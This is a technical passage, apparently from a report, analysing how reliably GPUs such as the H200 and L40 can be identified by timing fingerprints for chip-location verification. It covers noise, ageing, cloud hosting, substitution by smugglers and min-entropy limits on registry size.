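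These many measurements also come from a single pair of chips. Even if half of all pairs of L40s were indistinguishable, a researcher who rented two at random would have a 50% chance of getting a perfect score.

Some L40s are likely to have nearly identical fingerprints. The pattern of disabled SMs probably explains most of the difference between the two chips, and only two of the L40's 144 SMs are disabled. Fan and colleagues explain that Nvidia disables the H200's SMs in fixed neighbouring pairs. If the same is true of the L40, the disabled pair can be in only 72 places. Even if all 72 were equally common, a group of 24 L40s would contain on average about four pairs of chips with the same pattern.

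If two L40s had the same missing pair, an examiner would have to tell them apart by the differences of about one cycle that seem to come from individual transistors. Those differences might be enough, because the noise is far smaller, but nobody has yet reported trying this.

### Twenty-four H200s

Tee and Happel did the largest published test of this kind on a current AI chip. They rented 24 H200s on the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran their version of AtomicIncrement, the race for a shared counter, on each.

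Suppose a chip has three SMs, which race for two rounds without waiting for each other, and the counter starts at 0. The SMs reach the counter in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2. SM 1 reads 0 and 3, SM 2 reads 1 and 5, and SM 3 reads 2 and 4, so the fingerprint is 0, 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. In a repeat run of the same chip, the last two arrivals swap places and the fingerprint becomes 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. The L1 distance between the two runs is 2, all of it noise. On another chip the order is 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, which gives 1, 4, 0, 3, 2, 5. That fingerprint is 6 away from the first chip's original run and 4 away from its repeat, so the examiner can still tell the chips apart.

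The real program runs on all of an H200's SMs for many rounds. It starts with a warm-up and resynchronises the SMs at regular intervals. In each round, only one thread per SM competes. Tee and Happel say only that they changed AtomicIncrement to get more signal relative to the noise, but they probably chose one thread per SM because threads within an SM share its scheduler and its route to the counter, so the order among them probably reveals little about the chip. With one thread from each SM, the order depends much more on how quickly different parts of the chip can reach the counter.

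A number called a seed determines which thread competes and how long it waits before each attempt. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 chips, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as enrolled fingerprints and the other two as later readings to identify. They compared each later reading with all 192 enrolled fingerprints for the same seed and attributed it to the chip with the closest fingerprint. They repeated the analysis with different choices of the two later readings and combined the results.

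Tee and Happel identified the right chip from a single reading 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for guessing. When they took two readings and used whichever had the closer match, they identified it every time. They used plain distances and no machine learning.

Taking the better of two readings probably helps because the mistakes came from occasional bad runs. Tee and Happel note that fingerprints from one chip sometimes vary a lot. Suppose a bad run is 45 away from the right chip's closest record and 40 away from a wrong chip's. With that run alone, the examiner would name the wrong chip. But if the other run is only 10 away from the right chip's record, that is the closest match, and the examiner names the right chip.

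These results are for identification, whereas a location check usually needs verification. Tee and Happel did not publish a verification threshold or its error rates. No threshold would have been perfect for single readings, because in each mistake a wrong chip's record was closer to the reading than any of the right chip's eight records. Any threshold loose enough to accept the right chip would have accepted the wrong one too. Taking the better of two readings also gives a cheat two chances. If the two results were independent, a decoy that passes 1 per cent of single checks would pass almost 2 per cent of double ones.

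### What the confidence intervals cover

Tee and Happel report 95 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy of 97.3 to 99.5 per cent for single readings and 98.5 to 100 per cent for double ones. A standard formula gives the same ranges for 480 independent trials with six mistakes and 240 independent trials with none. Tee and Happel therefore appear to have treated every run, or every pair of runs, as independent.

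Repeated runs are good evidence of how noisy these 24 chips are, but they can't show how often two other H200s would be nearly alike. If each chip, rather than each run, counts as one trial, 24 successes out of 24 give an interval of about 86 to 100 per cent for the success rate. Even that interval applies only to identifying a chip among 24, because each chip added to the registry is another that could be mistaken for it.

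The rented chips' surroundings may also have made them easier to identify. If a chip's ten runs all took place in the same server, the examiner may have relied partly on installation variation. Tee and Happel say they still have to test the effects of transport, restarts and temperature changes, among other things.

### What the seeds add

The seeds are meant to stop an operator from recording a chip's fingerprint, shipping the chip away and replaying the recording. The manufacturer would enrol each chip with many secret seeds, and the examiner would use each seed only once. To check that different seeds give different fingerprints, Tee and Happel tested 8 of the GPUs, or similar ones, on 16 seeds. Fingerprints from different seeds were clearly further apart than fingerprints from the same seed.

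This means that a recording made with one seed would not pass as the answer to another, but the result does not show how much each new seed reveals about the chip. The seed changes which threads compete and how long they wait, so it would change the order of the race even if all H200s were physically identical. Much of the difference between the answers to two seeds could therefore be the same on every chip. A cheat with another H200 could measure that shared part and would then only have to predict how the missing chip deviates from it. Tee and Happel require that nobody should be able to calculate a chip's answer even with other GPUs' answers to the same seed, but the test on 16 seeds did not examine whether anyone could.

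Enrolling enough seeds to check a chip once a day for five years would also take nearly 12 hours. Each check uses up a seed, so the chip would need about 1,800, and each seed takes about 23 seconds to enrol (eight runs of 2.9 seconds). Using fewer runs per seed would save time but make a bad run more likely to spoil the record.

### How alike H200s are inside

Fan and colleagues' measurements suggest what the race might be detecting. An H200's SMs belong to eight clusters of up to 18 SMs each, and Nvidia does not publish which SMs are missing from a particular chip. To find out, the team used a feature that runs several blocks of threads within the same cluster, and recorded which SMs worked together. This located 124 SMs. The hardware never used the remaining eight in groups of more than two, so the team located them by measuring which SMs slowed each other down when reading at the same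 time, as SMs in the same cluster share a link to the cache. The procedure takes less than a minute per GPU, and its results matched those of a debugging tool on every card the team checked.

They mapped 28 H200s this way:

| H200s | Working SMs in the eight clusters |
|---|---|
| 23 | six clusters of 16, two of 18 |
| 3 | one of 12, three of 16, four of 18 |
| 1 | one of 14, four of 16, three of 18 |
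| 1 | one of 10, two of 16, five of 18 |

The 28 H200s form 378 pairs, and in 256 of them both chips have the same set of counts. The counts alone would therefore fail to distinguish two of these chips about two times out of three. The numbering of the SMs also helps little, because a fixed rule assigns the first 124 SMs to clusters in the same way on every chip of this model, and only the clusters of the last eight depend on the individual chip.

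The counts, however, don't show where the missing SMs are. In the most common group, six clusters are each missing one of their nine pairs of neighbouring SMs. There are 28 ways to choose the two complete clusters and 9⁶ ways to choose the missing pairs, which makes about 15 million arrangements. Some are probably much more common than others, since manufacturing defects may not be evenly spread and Nvidia can decide which chips to sell as H200s. Not every arrangement will produce a noticeably different race. The clusters also differ in which half of the cache they are close to, which affects timing because a cache read on an H200 takes about 309 cycles from the near half and 466 from the far half.

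If Tee and Happel's 24 chips were a similar mix, about 20 of them had the same counts, yet the race still distinguished them all. It must then have depended on a finer difference, which could be the positions of the missing SMs, how the clusters divide between the two halves, or the speed of individual transistors. Which one it was matters for a fleet, because two chips can have the same arrangement of working SMs but are very unlikely to have the same transistor speeds. To find out, someone would have to map a set of H200s with Fan and colleagues' method and then run the race on those with the same arrangement.

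### From two dozen chips to a fleet

Suppose a wrong chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a reading better than the right chip does. In a test of 24 chips, each is compared with 23 others, which makes 552 comparisons and about 0.06 expected mistakes. The researcher would most likely report 100 per cent accuracy. In a registry of 100,000 chips, an average of about ten wrong chips would match a reading better than the right one, so an examiner using the same fingerprint would almost always name the wrong buyer.

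Verification needs only one comparison, however many chips are in the registry, so Tee and Happel's results are more encouraging for confirming a chip's claimed identity than for tracing a recovered chip. But 24 chips are far too few to establish a false-match rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

Tee and Happel expect that a larger group would need more fingerprints per chip, both at enrolment and at verification. Repeated runs with the same seed reduce noise, but they can't separate two chips whose true fingerprints are the same. More seeds could separate them only if they bring out differences that the earlier seeds missed.

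The closest to a large-scale test so far is Hohentanner and colleagues' browser test on 500 devices. A test on several hundred H200s would be more informative, especially if it reported how similar the two most similar chips were as well as how often the program was right. Average accuracy can be high even when a few chips are nearly indistinguishable.

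## What heat, use, ageing and cloud hosting do to a fingerprint

An examiner might enrol a chip in a cool factory and measure it again three years later in a hot server room, under a newer driver. If the readings have drifted too far, the examiner will reject the right chip. Tee and Happel learned almost nothing about such drift from the 24 H200s because they did not set out to vary the conditions.

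### Shifts and changes of pattern

Subtracting each list's average, as in the earlier example, removes any change that is the same for every SM, but not a change in only some of them. Suppose that only chip A's third SM slows down by 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so that A measures 20, 24 and 23 instead of the 20, 24 and 21 in its record. The new measurements are 2 away from A's record and 1 away from C's (21, 24 and 23). After subtracting the averages, the distances are 2.7 from A and 1.3 from C, so the examiner still wrongly names C.

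A lower clock frequency lengthens all the times in proportion. If each takes 10 per cent longer, A's readings become 22, 26.4 and 23.1. Dividing by the average removes the effect of the slowdown, whereas subtracting the average leaves a small difference. Counting clock cycles instead of nanoseconds works as well as dividing, as long as everything being timed runs on the same clock. A GPU's main memory has its own clock, so a read that goes to main memory takes fewer processor cycles when the processor slows down.

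A race between SMs records the order in which they reach the counter, which should stay the same if all the SMs slow down equally. But two SMs that arrive at almost the same moment may switch order if heat delays one slightly more than the other.

### Heat, voltage and clock speed

Heat raises the resistance of a chip's wires and changes how fast its transistors switch. A drop in supply voltage, which can happen briefly when many blocks start work at once, slows the transistors. Both effects are partly common to the whole chip and partly local, since a busy block gets hotter than an idle one and draws more current through the wires around it. They also reverse quickly. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which rented cloud chips returned to their normal temperature within a few minutes.

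Automatic clock changes can also affect a fingerprint. Swift explains that on Linux, the computer's administrator can choose how an ordinary processor sets its frequency, for example by always using the highest one or by following the load. A single software setting could therefore change a fingerprint like Swift's, which is based on how a processor changes speed. GPUs also adjust their clocks automatically. An examiner could ask the operator to fix the clock during a check, but would have to trust the operator to do it.

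The best evidence on load comes from the L40 that Alpay and Başaran kept fully busy for an hour. They measured it every minute while it ran at 63°C. Each SM's average read time changed by at most 0.08 clock cycles, and the averages had the same pattern as when the chip was idle.

Individual read times shifted with the operating conditions, even though their average hardly moved. Alpay and Başaran trained a program on the idle chip to work out which SM it was running on from 32 read times, each for a different place in memory. Under load, that program identified the right SM only 8.5 per cent of the time, while a program trained under load was right 91.4 per cent of the time.

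This test was about recognising an SM, and Alpay and Başaran do not report whether they could still tell their two L40s apart after enrolling them idle and checking them under load. Still, the result suggests that a fingerprint using only the averages will be steadier but contain less information for separating similar chips. An examiner who used all the detail would need a record from a chip working under conditions similar to those during the check.

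A memory fingerprint also varies slightly from one reading to the next. *NoisFre* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2021) lists thermal noise, supply voltage changes and ageing as causes. DRAM cells lose charge faster when warm, so more bits change during the same wait.

### Ageing under load

Transistors slow down with use, and one of the main causes is bias temperature instability. While a transistor is switched on, the voltage on its gate gradually traps charge in and around the thin insulating layer beneath the gate. The trapped charge raises the transistor's threshold voltage, so the transistor switches more slowly. Higher voltages and temperatures speed up the trapping. When the voltage goes away, some of the charge escapes and the transistor partly recovers.

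Drewes and colleagues measured the effect on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange. They could therefore build a very precise timer on the chip itself, which nobody can do on a GPU. They put a new FPGA in an oven at 60°C and held 64 signal paths at a constant 0 or 1 for 200 hours. Once an hour, they briefly loaded the timer and measured the difference between the travel times of a falling and a rising signal along each path.

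After 200 hours, the difference had shifted by 10 to 11 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on paths that a signal crosses in 10,000 picoseconds, or about 0.1 per cent of the travel time. The shift was in opposite directions on paths held at 0 and paths held at 1. The team then reversed all the values. The difference returned to its starting value in about 30 to 50 hours on paths that had held a 1, but took more than 200 hours on those that had held a 0.

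The team repeated the first part on an FPGA rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which may have been in use for up to four years. The shift on the longest paths was at most 2 picoseconds. Drewes and colleagues think it was smaller because the rented chip was already worn, and its temperature also varied. The shift still revealed which paths had held a 0 and which a 1. AWS wipes its FPGAs between customers, which erases data but does not undo wear. In a last experiment, the team imitated one customer taking over an FPGA from another. They held secret values on the paths for 200 hours without taking measurements, then set every path to 0 and measured for 25 hours. The paths that had held a 1 recovered visibly, which revealed the old values.

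The opposite shifts matter more for fingerprinting than the leaked secrets do. Ageing changed the pattern according to what each part of the chip had been doing, and normalising would not remove such a change. On a GPU, an SM that works harder than its neighbours would probably also age faster.

Whether this would spoil a GPU fingerprint depends on what the fingerprint detects. Most of the difference between the two L40s, about 12 cycles out of 278 or more than 4 per cent, probably came from which SMs were disabled. Ageing does not change that layout, so a shift of 0.1 per cent would hardly matter. But two chips with the same layout might differ by only about one cycle, or 0.4 per cent, and ageing could erase a good part of that difference. The comparison is rough, because the two studies measured different things on different chips. Counting whole cycles may also hide much of the ageing,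 because a GPU's clock gives each step a fixed time and a slightly slower transistor will usually still finish within it.

Ageing also affects memory. *MEMOMETER*, a study of fingerprints based on the start-up values of small memory circuits in FPGAs, simulated five years of ageing on five chips. After one simulated week, the number of stable bits in the 5,180-bit fingerprint fell from 5,032 to 4,755 on the first chip and from 5,038 to 4,626 on the second. Two different chips disagreed on about half of their bits on average, so an examiner could still easily recognise a chip that had lost several hundred stable bits.

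The large drop in the first week and the small shifts on Amazon's older FPGA suggest that a chip changes fastest when it is new. But the best time to enrol a chip is before its first sale. A manufacturer could run each chip under load for several days before enrolling it, which would take time and electricity but might keep the record matching the chip for longer.

### Restarts, moves, repairs and new software

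Switching a chip off does not restore it to its original state. Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Zick and colleagues stressed an FPGA at high temperature for 922 hours and left it without power for several weeks. They could still detect traces of the stress, although they needed a much more precise external clock. A restart can also change measurements for reasons unrelated to wear. For example, the system may put a program's data in a different part of memory, which can change an SM's read times.

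Laor and colleagues came closest to testing a graphics processor over time. For 24 days they repeatedly started a browser on 21 identical desktop computers, collected DrawnApart traces for 20 or 40 minutes, closed the browser and waited four hours. They trained their classifier on only the first four rounds. It did better than guessing throughout, but its accuracy fell slightly in Chrome while staying stable in Firefox. Accuracy was also lower than in their main laboratory tests, possibly because they kept restarting the browser. The computers had ordinary desktop graphics processors and were in one temperature-controlled room, and restarting a browser is a much milder disturbance than switching off a server.

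Moving a chip changes its installation variation, and transport could also loosen the contact between the chip and its heat sink, making the chip run hotter. Repairs range from a new fan to a new GPU. If a technician replaces a failed GPU, the fingerprint should change completely, and the registry needs a trustworthy record of the replacement. Without that record, an examiner can't distinguish an honest repair from a substitution, and a smuggler can claim that a missing chip failed and was replaced.

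A driver update can change how the GPU schedules work or how the system compiles a fingerprinting program for the chip. It could shift the readings of a whole fleet overnight without any physical change. Ideally, the examiner would measure each chip just before and just after the update to see how far the software alone had moved the readings. Running every check with the same fixed driver is simpler, but it means taking the server out of normal service.

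Tee and Happel have not yet tested their fingerprints against restarts, transport, temperature changes and years of use, and the other data-centre GPU tests leave the same gaps. The longest run at full load, on a desktop RTX 5090, lasted only six hours, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* gives its typical temperature as 62°C. That run therefore provides a lot of evidence about noise at a steady temperature but very little about the effects of temperature changes. A laboratory with 20 GPUs of one model could test much of this cheaply by measuring them at several controlled temperatures, restarting them repeatedly, swapping them between servers and repeating everything six months later.

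### When the chip is in someone else's cloud

A customer who rents a GPU usually gets a virtual machine, one of several that a control program runs on the same physical server. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer. The customer may have a whole GPU or only a share of one. Customers can share a chip by taking turns using all of it or by each using a different part at the same time (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA*). AWS did not let customers share an FPGA at the same time because of security concerns, according to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020). But sharing is already in use on cloud GPUs, according to Fathy and colleagues (2025).

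Fingerprinting is easier when customers take turns using a chip, because the fingerprinting program then has the whole chip to itself. The chip may still be warm from the previous customer's work, though. If several customers use the chip at the same time, their memory traffic can delay some SMs more than others and change the pattern.

Nvidia also lets operators divide some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own SMs and share of the memory. A program can measure only the part it runs in. If it can reach 16 of an H200's 132 SMs, the examiner must work out which 16 they are before comparing their readings with the record. An examiner would do better to insist on using the whole chip. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run once, but clearing other customers' work off the chip could take far longer.

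Cloud companies also move work between machines. This is a problem for customers checking whether they still have the same GPU, since a new fingerprint may only mean that the company has assigned them another one. An export inspector wants to identify the chips regardless of whose work they are doing, but cannot choose which chip receives the fingerprinting program and has to rely on the company to send it to the right one.

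The closest precedent for fingerprinting rented data-centre hardware is *Fingerprinting Cloud FPGA Infrastructures* (Tian, Xiong et al., 2020). AWS hides the built-in serial numbers of its FPGAs from customers, so the team tried to recognise each circuit board by how its DRAM loses data when it is not refreshed. Customers cannot turn off refresh, but AWS let them replace the circuit on an FPGA while keeping the data in memory. The team loaded a circuit that filled 512 kilobytes of memory with 1s, then replaced it with one that had no memory controller, so nothing refreshed the cells. After 120 seconds they reloaded the first circuit and recorded which bits had changed.

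Tian and colleagues compared two readings by dividing the number of bits that had changed in both by the number that had changed in at least one. This measure, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical readings and 0 for readings with no changed bits in common. If bits 3, 8 and 20 change in one reading and bits 3, 8 and 31 in another, two bits change in both and four in at least one, so the index is 0.5.

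AWS rented out the FPGAs in groups of one, two or eight boards. The team rented each type 60 times, which gave 660 board measurements for less than $100. For the single boards, the index was either close to 0 or between 0.5 and 1. The team treated two measurements with an index above 0.5 as coming from the same board. By that rule, the 660 measurements came from 86 different boards.

Tian and colleagues had no serial numbers to check against, so they used the fingerprints themselves to decide whether two readings came from the same board. They therefore could not measure an error rate. The clear gap is still encouraging, as is the fact that when one board in a group of eight reappeared, the other seven reappeared with it. Chance matches would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

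The team also followed the memory of a rented board for about three days and saw the number of changed bits rise and fall, which they attributed to the temperature of the data centre. These swings could distort the comparison. Suppose three bits change on a cool day, and the same three plus three others change on a hot day. The index is 3/6, or 0.5, which is right at the limit even though the memory and its leakiest cells are the same. An examiner could reduce the problem by waiting less time when the memory is warm, so that roughly the same number of bits change.

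The method identifies a board's memory, and Tian and colleagues assumed that the memory always stays with the same FPGA. That assumption would be safer for an H200, whose main memory is in the same package as the processor. But the method would not work unchanged on an H200, because an ordinary GPU program cannot replace the memory controller.

*PhasePrint* (2025) later identified AWS FPGAs by the timing of circuits on the chip itself. It ran a test circuit slightly too fast, so that some signals arrived late, and used the positions of the resulting errors as a fingerprint. A classifier distinguished 300 FPGAs in four AWS regions with more than 99 per cent accuracy. That is far more chips than in any published test on data-centre GPUs, and it shows that chips in a working cloud can have usable fingerprints. A GPU program may not get as clear a signal, since GPU users cannot build their own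 test circuits.

The FPGA researchers also differed from an export inspector in that they were customers trying to learn something the cloud company wanted to hide, and the company had no reason to fake their readings. In a location check, the company may be the suspect. Jin and colleagues point out that a malicious cloud provider is a stronger opponent than a malicious customer, because it has physical access to the hardware and full control over it. It can change the cooling, the clock or the driver, run other work during a check, or refuse the check altogether. Tian and colleagues listed several ways AWS could block their method, such as clearing the memory whenever a customer loads a circuit with no memory controller.

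### Errors across a fleet

Tee and Happel's program misidentified the chip in 1.2 per cent of single readings. If a check of a chip's claimed identity had the same error rate, each round of checks on 100,000 correctly declared chips would wrongly fail 1,200 of them, before any drift. With one round a day and independent errors, about 30 per cent of the chips would fail at least once in a month. If drift raised the error rate to 3 per cent, 3,000 chips would fail each round.

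These failures also help a smuggler hide missing chips. Suppose 300 of the 100,000 chips are missing and their substitutes always fail the check. The examiner sees about 1,500 failures instead of 1,200 and can't tell which are the substitutes. The examiner can recheck the chips that failed. If the errors are independent, only about 14 honest chips will fail again, along with all 300 substitutes.

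Repeating the check helps much less if the errors have a lasting cause. If overheated racks cause half of the failures among honest chips, about 600 honest chips will fail again a minute later. The second check should therefore happen under different conditions, perhaps the next day or after the operator has let the chip cool.

Gao and colleagues make memory fingerprints more reliable before comparing them by dividing the bits into groups and using the majority value of each group. If six of the seven bits in a group are 1s, two of them can flip and the majority will still be 1. If only four are 1s, a single flip can reverse the result, so they leave out groups with such narrow majorities. In tests on 119 memory chips, they could produce a 128-bit key with a failure rate below one in a million from a single enrolment. However, each reliable bit uses up many original bits, which leaves less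 information for telling chips apart. When racing SMs, an examiner could similarly ignore pairs that finish almost together.

Tee and Happel suggest two other remedies: predicting how conditions change a fingerprint and correcting for it, or enrolling each chip under a range of conditions. Enrolling a chip for five years of daily checks takes nearly 12 hours, and doing so at three temperatures would take about 35.

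Extra records also give a wrong chip more chances to match. Suppose the registry holds chip A's normal record of 20, 24 and 21 and a second record of 22, 25 and 22 from a hot day. Someone presents chip C as A, and it measures 22, 24 and 23. That is 4 away from A's normal record, which is too far to pass, but only 2 away from the hot-day record, so the examiner accepts it. Using only the record for the current temperature would prevent this, provided the operator cannot fake the temperature reading.

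The examiner could instead update the record after each successful check. This needs no extra enrolment and copes well with slow drift as the chip ages, but one false match can change what the examiner will accept in future. In the earlier example, C once measured 21, 24 and 22 and passed as A, because it was exactly 2 away from A's record. Suppose the examiner then moves the record halfway towards that reading, to 20.5, 24 and 21.5. C's usual reading of 21, 24 and 23 is now 2 away instead of 3, so C passes on an ordinary day. Each further update after C passes moves the record closer to C.

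An operator could cheat without waiting for a lucky reading. While chip A is still in the rack, the operator could use heat, clock settings or background work to push its readings slightly closer to chip C's at each check. Every reading would pass, and after enough updates to the stored fingerprint, the operator could ship A away and leave C in its place.

The best protection is to keep the original record and limit how far all the updates together can move from it. That limit must be small compared with the distance between the most similar chips, or a substitute chip's fingerprint will fall within it. If ageing alone moves a chip's fingerprint past the limit, the examiner needs other proof that the chip is the same one, such as an inspector's visit, before accepting a new record.

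## Min-entropy and the limits it sets on identification

A fingerprint with thousands of measurements can be nearly useless if most of them are the same on every chip. The number of chips a fingerprint can distinguish depends on how hard it is to predict before anyone measures the chip. Min-entropy expresses that difficulty in bits. An examiner can use it to work out how large a registry could grow before false matches become likely, and how much noise reduces that size.

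### Counting bits by the best guess

Suppose every chip's fingerprint, once rounded, has one of eight values, all equally common. Anyone who guesses a new chip's fingerprint will be right one time in eight. Eight is 2³, so the fingerprint has 3 bits of min-entropy. If one value instead occurs on half of all chips, someone who always guesses that value will be right half the time. The min-entropy is only 1 bit, however rare the other seven values are. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) defines min-entropy in general as H = −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most common value.

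Studies of fingerprinting more often report Shannon entropy than min-entropy. Shannon entropy is the average of −log₂ of each value's probability, weighted by that probability. *Browser Fingerprinting* (Laperdrix, Bielova and colleagues, 2019), a survey of how websites recognise browsers, uses it to compare the major studies. The two measures are equal when all values are equally common, but they can differ greatly when some values are much more common than others.

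Suppose half of all chips share one fingerprint, and the other half are spread evenly over 1,048,576 (2²⁰) rare ones. The shared fingerprint has a probability of 1/2, which counts as 1 bit. Each rare one has a probability of 2⁻²¹, or 21 bits. The Shannon entropy is the average, 11 bits, the same as for 2,048 equally common fingerprints. The min-entropy is the smallest, 1 bit. If a smuggler ships away a chip with the shared fingerprint, half the chips on the market could pass for it. Spreading the rare half over 2⁴⁰ fingerprints would raise the Shannon entropy to 21 bits without making that substitution any harder.

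Shannon's measure suits long-run averages, such as how much data a noisy line can carry. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that it is misleading when an adversary sees only one or a few outputs. Smith (2011) surveys the alternative theory, which measures how vulnerable a secret is to a single guess. A location check resembles the single-guess case, because a decoy has to pass the particular check it is given.

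Real measurements can be just as lopsided. Laperdrix and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mowery and Shacham had browsers draw a test image. The 300 samples contained 50 different renderings, but 172 samples were identical, which gives a min-entropy of 0.8 bits. The 28 H200s that Fan and colleagues mapped had four different patterns in the counts of working SMs across their eight clusters, but 23 chips had the same pattern. In that sample, the counts have a Shannon entropy of 0.92 bits and a min-entropy of 0.28 bits.

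Collision entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that two chips drawn at random have the same fingerprint. In the example where half the chips share a fingerprint, two chips match almost only when both come from that half, which happens one time in four, so the collision entropy is about 2 bits. Collision entropy is always at least the min-entropy and at most twice the min-entropy. The upper limit holds because, if the most common fingerprint has probability p, two chips both have it with probability p², and other matches can only add to that.

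### How well a reading reveals the chip

An investigator who has recovered a chip wants to know how likely the best guess about its identity is to be right once the reading is in. Suppose a registry holds four chips, a recovered chip is equally likely to be any of them, and a crude program gives one of three readings. Noise means that the same chip doesn't always give the same reading:

| Chip | Fast (%) | Medium (%) | Slow (%) |
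|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The investigator does best by naming A after a fast reading, B after a medium one and D after a slow one. This correctly identifies the chip for 90 per cent of readings from A, 80 per cent from B, 90 per cent from D and none from C, an average of 65 per cent over the four chips.

Conditional min-entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of this success rate, here 0.62 bits. König, Renner and Schaffner proved in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy* (2008) that a more general quantity from quantum theory has exactly this meaning when the secret is ordinary data. Before the reading, the investigator had one chance in four of guessing correctly, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the reading revealed 1.38 bits.

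The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the success rate for any fingerprint. With N equally likely chips, the success rate is the sum of the highest probability in each column, divided by N. *Bayes Security* (2020) uses this sum to measure how much information a system leaks. No probability can exceed 100 per cent, so with M different readings the sum is at most M and the success rate is at most M/N. In the example the limit is 3/4, or 75 per cent, and noise lowers the success rate to 65 per cent.

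No classifier can exceed this limit. If the only usable difference between L40s were which one of their 72 pairs of SMs is disabled, an investigator with a registry of 100,000 chips would name the right one at most 0.07 per cent of the time, even with perfect measurements.

Dodis and colleagues average the chance of success before taking the logarithm. Suppose half of all readings identify the chip with certainty, leaving 0 bits of uncertainty, while the other half leave about a million equally likely candidates, or 20 bits. The investigator succeeds half the time, so the correct answer is 1 bit. Averaging the 0 and the 20 would instead give 10 bits, which implies success about once in a thousand attempts. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) distinguishes Dodis and colleagues' average from a stricter version based on the single most revealing reading, which would be 0 bits here.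 The stricter version suits someone protecting a secret, but the average is more useful for tracing chips.

In Tee and Happel's test, a guess without any reading would have been right one time in 24, which is 4.58 bits of uncertainty. With a single reading, they identified the chip 98.8 per cent of the time, which leaves about 0.02 bits. The fingerprint therefore provided about 4.57 of the possible 4.58 bits. This test could not have distinguished a fingerprint good enough for a thousand chips from one good enough for a billion, because both would have scored close to 100 per cent.

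The same sum puts some of the earlier results on one scale:

| Test | Devices | Correct (%) | Bits revealed | Most the test could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawnApart, Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7 | 3.87 | 4.52 |
| Tee and Happel's H200s, single reading | 24 | 98.8 | 4.57 | 4.58 |
| PhasePrint, cloud FPGAs | 300 | over 99 | over 8.21 | 8.23 |
| AtomicIncrement in browsers | 500 | 70 | 8.45 | 8.97 |

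AtomicIncrement's 70 per cent accuracy among 500 devices therefore represents far more information than the 98.8 per cent among 24. Even DrawnApart's 5.4 per cent outside the laboratory, about a hundred times better than chance, amounts to between 6 and 7 bits. In a mixed group of devices, though, some of those bits identify only the model.

Researchers often divide an entropy by the largest value their sample allows, so they can compare samples of different sizes. Graßhoff, Adamsky and Schiffner (2023) build such a score in *Smartphones in a Microwave*, where they identify phones by the time between Bluetooth broadcasts. Their laboratory test had 15 phones, so the entropy could be at most 3.9 bits. Dividing by the maximum hides this limit, because a perfect score is the same for 15 phones as for 15 million.

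### How often another chip matches

A decoy only has to match the record of the chip it replaces. Suppose for now that the examiner accepts only exact matches, and that the missing chip has fingerprint x. A chip drawn at random from production has the same fingerprint with probability p(x). By the definition of min-entropy, the most common fingerprint has probability 2⁻ᴴ, so the chance of a false match is at most 2⁻ᴴ. The same limit applies to someone who makes up a fingerprint without measuring any chip, since their best guess is the most common value.

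In a search among N enrolled chips, each wrong chip has at most a 2⁻ᴴ chance of matching, so the probability of at least one false match is at most N × 2⁻ᴴ. Checking that all the chips in a registry are different involves N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the limit becomes N(N − 1)/2 × 2⁻ᴴ. Solving for H gives the min-entropy that is enough for each task. For a search among a million chips with at most a 1 per cent chance of a false match, 26.6 bits is enough, because 2ᴴ is then about 100 million.

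| Task | 1,000 chips | 450,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for N different labels | 10.0 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| One check, false match at most one in a million | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| One search, at most 1% chance of a false match | 16.6 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| All chips different with 99% probability | 25.6 | 43.2 | 45.5 |

The first row is log₂ N, the minimum number of bits needed to give each of N chips its own label. A manufacturer can reach this minimum by assigning serial numbers, because it can avoid repeating them. Fingerprints arise by chance, so they need more bits to avoid matches. If a million chips had fingerprints drawn from 2²⁰ (slightly more than a million) equally likely values, about six in ten chips would share theirs with at least one other chip, and there would be roughly 477,000 matching pairs.

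Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, calls this the biometric birthday problem, because in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a system wrongly matches one pair in a thousand, which Daugman considers good performance for face recognition, a false match is more likely than not in a group of only 38 people. At one in a million, that takes 1,177 people. A chip fingerprint with that error rate would be respectable for checking one claimed identity, but an examiner looking for duplicate entries would probably accuse an honest owner before reaching 1,200 chips.

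A fingerprint that is unique in a small collection may therefore not be unique in a larger one. Laperdrix and colleagues report that 89.4 per cent of desktop browser fingerprints were unique in a 2016 collection of about 106,000, but only 35.7 per cent in a 2018 collection of about 1.8 million. They attribute the fall to the larger number of fingerprints and to a difference in visitors, since the earlier study's website attracted people interested in privacy.

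The figures in the table are sufficient but not always necessary. If the chips are independent random draws, the expected number of matching pairs depends on the collision entropy, which may be up to twice the min-entropy. An examiner who wants a registry without duplicates may therefore need less min-entropy than the last row shows. But an owner whose chip has the most common fingerprint would still face a higher risk of a match than other owners, and a smuggler would choose such a chip to ship.

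A smuggler who measures 4,096 chips and leaves the closest one as a substitute has 4,096 chances of a match, which offsets 12 bits of min-entropy. Keeping the risk of a successful substitution at one in a million then requires 32 bits instead of 20. Chips from one wafer may also resemble each other more than chips from production as a whole. If so, a buyer who receives many chips from the same wafer is more likely to find a match than the formula predicts.

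### Long fingerprints with few bits

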